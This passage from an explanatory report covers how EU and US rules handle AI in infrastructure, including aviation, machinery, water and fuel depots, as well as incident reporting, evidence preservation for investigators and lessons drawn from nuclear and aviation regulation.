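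The amendments are more helpful to a plant that builds on somebody else's AI. If a company turns a general product into a high-risk system, it takes on the legal duties of the provider. The original supplier must then give the company technical documents, describe known limitations and failure modes, and provide access for testing. Legal 500 puts the maximum fine for breaking this duty at €15 million or 3% of turnover. The duty doesn't apply if the supplier has clearly stated that nobody may turn its product into a high-risk system. A water company should check for such a statement before it buys a chatbot, because it could become responsible for a model it has no right to examine.

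### Aviation and machinery

Most of the AI Act doesn't apply directly to aircraft, but the EU has to take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes aviation rules. The 2026 amendments extended this duty to more of those rules. EASA had already published a proposal, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025, with detailed specifications for trustworthy AI based on the Act's requirements. EASA expects the proposal to maintain the current level of safety.

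For an aircraft maker, the safety target stays the same, but a trained model needs extra evidence, such as learning assurance. EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness* sets out a four-part plan for the work. The agency first writes a general framework, then develops generic ways for companies to show that they comply. It next adapts the rules for the aviation activities named in the Act, and finally those for other activities, such as running an aerodrome.

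The plan lists 17 sets of rules to amend, from aircraft design to the licensing of air traffic controllers. That is a lot of work, and each sector that takes this route has to do something similar. Sector regulators also need new skills, since an aviation authority may have excellent engineers but nobody who can evaluate a training set. EASA advises authorities to work out what expertise, documents and test evidence they need, and which parts of the evidence someone else should assess.

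Machinery moved to the same kind of arrangement in July 2026. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) gives the example of a vision system that detects people near a machine. Under the original rules, its maker might have had to assess the system under the AI Act and then the whole machine under machinery law. Now one assessment under machinery law should be enough.

EUROGIP, a French organisation that follows workplace risks, warns that the result depends on what the Commission writes. The new Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027, but the Commission has until August 2028 to add the detailed AI requirements. For up to 18 months, the vision system will have to meet the regulation's general safety requirements without the detailed AI ones.

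### The division of work in the United States

The EU and the US can regulate the same medical device differently. In the EU, software that reads scans may have to satisfy both medical-device law and the AI Act. In the US, the FDA reviews it under medical-device law and issues guidance on how that law applies to AI. As described earlier, the FDA can approve a manufacturer's planned changes in advance, which shows that a sector regulator can deal with retraining without a general AI law.

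This works because the FDA can keep a device off the market. Many infrastructure regulators have less power. Private companies own much of US infrastructure, as the Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* (2026) notes, and the government has relied heavily on partnerships with them to improve cybersecurity. *An Improvised Patchwork*, based on interviews with more than 40 policymakers and senior managers, found that these partnerships vary widely in how well they work, and that regulatory pressure on companies was one of the main predictors of success. Voluntary guidance on AI may likewise be least effective where no regulator can enforce requirements.

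Some states regulate the developers of the most capable models. Since January 2026, California has required them to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's law, which takes effect in January 2027, requires reports within 72 hours. These laws deal with very large models and catastrophic risks, so they don't cover a small neural network that reads fuel tank levels. They might cover a language model used in a water plant, but the duties would fall on the model's developer, and neither law would govern whether the plant may let the model change the chlorine dose.

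### What 292 policy documents ask of infrastructure

Leaving the existing rules alone is a good choice only if those rules are strong. *Beyond the IT Checklist*, by Jablonski, Wells and colleagues at George Mason University (2026), examines how strong the rules are in US cybersecurity policy. It sorts the obligations in 292 policy documents on critical infrastructure from 2000 to 2025 by purpose: anticipating a failure, withstanding it, recovering from it or adapting afterwards.

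Most obligations concerned anticipation and consisted of plans, staffing rules and other documentation, according to Help Net Security's *The checklist problem behind critical infrastructure cyber safety*. Of the obligations to withstand a failure, 87% referred companies to outside technical standards. In 61% of those cases, the standard was a general IT catalogue, which covers topics like passwords and logging but not the analysis of physical hazards. About half of the obligations to withstand a failure therefore referred companies to a document written mainly to protect data.

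The researchers found only eight recovery obligations for systems that control physical equipment, and seven of them required the company to notify the government. A plant could meet all seven with no way to reach a safe state after its computers fail.

Rules designed for data can create hazards. Locking an account after several wrong passwords keeps out attackers, but in 2023 such lockouts stopped operators from accessing building controls during emergencies. Electronic locks that stay shut when they fail protect property but can trap people in a fire. Encryption can delay a message by more than a tenth of a second, which is the longest delay some safety functions allow.

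The study counts obligations in documents, so it can't show what plants do, and one strict rule may achieve more than twenty weak ones. Defence and national-security documents are over-represented. The documents concern cybersecurity, so the findings don't show that rules on pressure vessels or aircraft are weak. Help Net Security reports that dams face hard engineering requirements from their federal regulator, while a company under general cyber policy may need only a plan on file.

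Jablonski and colleagues want companies to show which physical hazard each control addresses, build assurance cases for recovery, and install fallbacks that need no computer, such as mechanical interlocks. All three would help with AI too, since a mechanical interlock also guards against a model's mistakes.

The best choice for a regulator therefore depends on the rules and powers already in place. Aviation has demanding targets and a regulator that can refuse approval, so it makes sense to add requirements for evidence about AI to its existing rules. A waterworks that is only required to keep a plan would gain little from adding a chapter on AI to it. It first needs a rule about reaching a safe state, and a general AI law can provide some minimum requirements in the meantime.

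### Reporting accidents and near misses

No set of rules will cover every way a model can fail, so regulators also need to hear about failures. The aviation industry learns from small mistakes as well as crashes. Since 1976, US pilots, controllers and mechanics have been able to report safety problems confidentially to NASA, which has no power to punish them. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, generally doesn't penalise people for an accidental violation if they report it to NASA within ten days.

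After a plane crash, an agency separate from the regulator, such as the NTSB in the US or the BEA in France, investigates to prevent another accident. US law keeps the NTSB's reports out of lawsuits for damages. The investigator's independence from the regulator matters because the regulator's own decisions may have contributed to the crash. According to *Unsafe at any AUC*, Boeing argued to regulators that the success of a similar system on a military tanker was sufficient evidence for the 737 MAX's system, although the two differed in important ways. A regulator that had accepted such an argument would find it hard to investigate its own decision impartially.

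The AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to report serious incidents to the authorities. The general deadline is 15 days after the provider becomes aware of the incident. This shortens to 10 days for a death and 2 days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.

These duties leave out most near misses. Suppose the camera model reads a full tank as 60% full, and a float switch stops the pump in time. Nobody is hurt and no petrol escapes, so the depot may have nothing to report. Yet the same model could be running at 50 other depots, and one of their float switches may be broken. Regulators could require depots to report every case in which a guard had to correct a model. Staff would also need protection from blame, since many of these reports would show that someone had trusted the model too much.

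The US has gone further for automated vehicles. Since 2021, NHTSA has required companies to report certain crashes, and they must now report the most serious ones within five days. The reports cover crashes regardless of who was at fault, which helps researchers find patterns that a single company might overlook. But they don't include cases where a car drives past a stopped school bus without hitting anyone. Police citations helped reveal that Waymo's cars were doing this.

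Even complete reports don't give a failure rate unless someone also records how much the systems were used. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) explains that reports can increase because a technology has become more dangerous, because more people use it, or because the press has taken an interest. Suppose reported misreadings rise from 10 to 30 a year while the number of depots using the model rises from 100 to 600. The number of reports per depot has halved even though the total has tripled.

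Abraham and colleagues studied this problem in self-driving cars, where California requires companies testing them to report collisions and miles driven. A public database built largely from press reports contained 75 incidents over more than ten years. Reports appeared an average of 170 days after the event, and 57% of months had no incidents. They concluded that statistical models couldn't determine the true risk from such data alone, and recommended that experts judge whether a type of incident is rare, spreading or under control. Regulators of AI in infrastructure could avoid much of this guesswork by requiring plants to report hours of use along with incidents.

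### What an investigator needs from an opaque model

After the crash of Air France 447, the flight recorders lay on the seabed for almost two years. Until searchers found them, investigators had some wreckage and a series of automatic fault messages, and could not explain why the aircraft had fallen. Investigators of an AI failure can face a similar problem if nobody has kept the right records. If the tank camera caused a spill, the evidence would be divided between the depot and its supplier.

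| Evidence | What it could establish | Who probably holds it |
|---|---|---|
| The original picture | Whether the model repeats the mistake, and which changes to the picture correct it | The depot, if it saved the picture |
| The exact version of the model and the software around it | What was running at the time | The supplier |
| Times of outputs, alarms and commands | What the operator could see, and whether the valve responded | The depot |
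| Training and test data | Whether the developers had included similar pictures | The supplier |
| Records of changes | Whether someone had replaced the lens, the lighting or the model | Both |

The picture and the model version have to be the same ones involved in the spill. If the supplier has retrained the model since then, the new version may read the picture correctly, but that doesn't show how the old one read it. The software that prepares the picture also has to be the same, because cropping or compressing the picture differently can change the answer.

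Saving all the pictures is practical for a tank. At one 200-kilobyte picture a second, a camera produces about 17 gigabytes a day, or roughly half a terabyte a month. A car with many cameras produces far more, so its maker might keep full recordings only from the minutes around a sudden stop or conflicting sensor readings. That would miss failures in which nothing seemed wrong at the time.

Language models are harder to investigate. Their output is partly random, so running the same model on the same question may not reproduce the answer. The investigator therefore needs the original answer, everything the model had read before giving it, and a record of each command an agent sent. If the model runs on the supplier's computers, the plant may not have a copy of any version.

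The AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically and providers to keep the logs they control for at least six months. That could be too short to detect and investigate a slow decline in performance. In the scratched-lens example, detection alone took the depot more than five months. A log could also record "60% full" without saving the picture behind that reading. For safety functions, a regulator should specify which inputs to save and require the supplier to keep every version of the system for as long as any plant's records might be traced to it.

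After a spill, a supplier will want to correct the model quickly. The Act prohibits providers from altering a system in a way that could affect a later investigation until they have informed the authorities. A simple precaution is to store a copy of each released version with an independent organisation. The supplier could then correct the running model without destroying evidence, and the investigator wouldn't have to rely on the company under investigation for a copy.

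Even with all this, investigators may never find out why a model misread a picture, but they can still find out why its mistake led to a spill. Much of the NTSB's report on the Tempe crash concerned the disabled braking, the inattentive operator and the lack of a safety plan. Other companies could learn from those findings without understanding why the software classified objects as it did.

### Lessons from nuclear power and aviation

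Writers on AI regulation often recommend copying these two industries. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear technology. Those about safety regulation recommend that developers show in advance that risks are below a set limit, that an outside expert body check them, and that companies decide beforehand which events they will report. They also consider nuclear liability law, which often makes a plant's operator liable for damage, caps that liability and requires insurance.

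Hatz also lists reasons to be cautious about the comparison: AI is software that spreads easily, it changes quickly, private companies control most of it, and people disagree about its risks. Hatz still finds the comparison useful, partly because it helps to know which policies wouldn't work for AI. Many of the works concern weapons treaties or extremely capable future models, so they are less useful to someone approving a camera at a fuel depot.

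Nuclear and aviation rules already apply to AI functions inside reactors and aircraft, so regulators there don't need to borrow rules by analogy. Copying those rules in other industries is harder. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps at least two resident inspectors at each of about 54 operating nuclear sites. Doing the same for the country's roughly 50,000 community water systems would take about 100,000 inspectors. Water regulators would do better to have specialists assess a widely used model once, then check that each plant uses it within its approved limits and has a working fallback.

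Nuclear liability law would also need changes. Making the operator responsible gives it good reason to maintain the plant's guards. But if the operator bore the whole cost of a faulty model, the supplier would have less reason to fix it, even though the supplier may be the only one able to. The amended AI Act's duties to share documents and test access help with this. A regulator could go further by making suppliers pay for faults they knew about and didn't disclose.

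Aviation is a closer match because many aircraft share a design, just as many plants may share a model, so one investigation can benefit them all. This benefit depends on the design staying the same long enough for the finding to be useful. If a supplier retrains its model every month and an investigation takes a year, the final report may describe a version that no plant still uses. Investigators should publish the conditions that triggered a failure as soon as they can reproduce it, so that plants can test their current version under those conditions.
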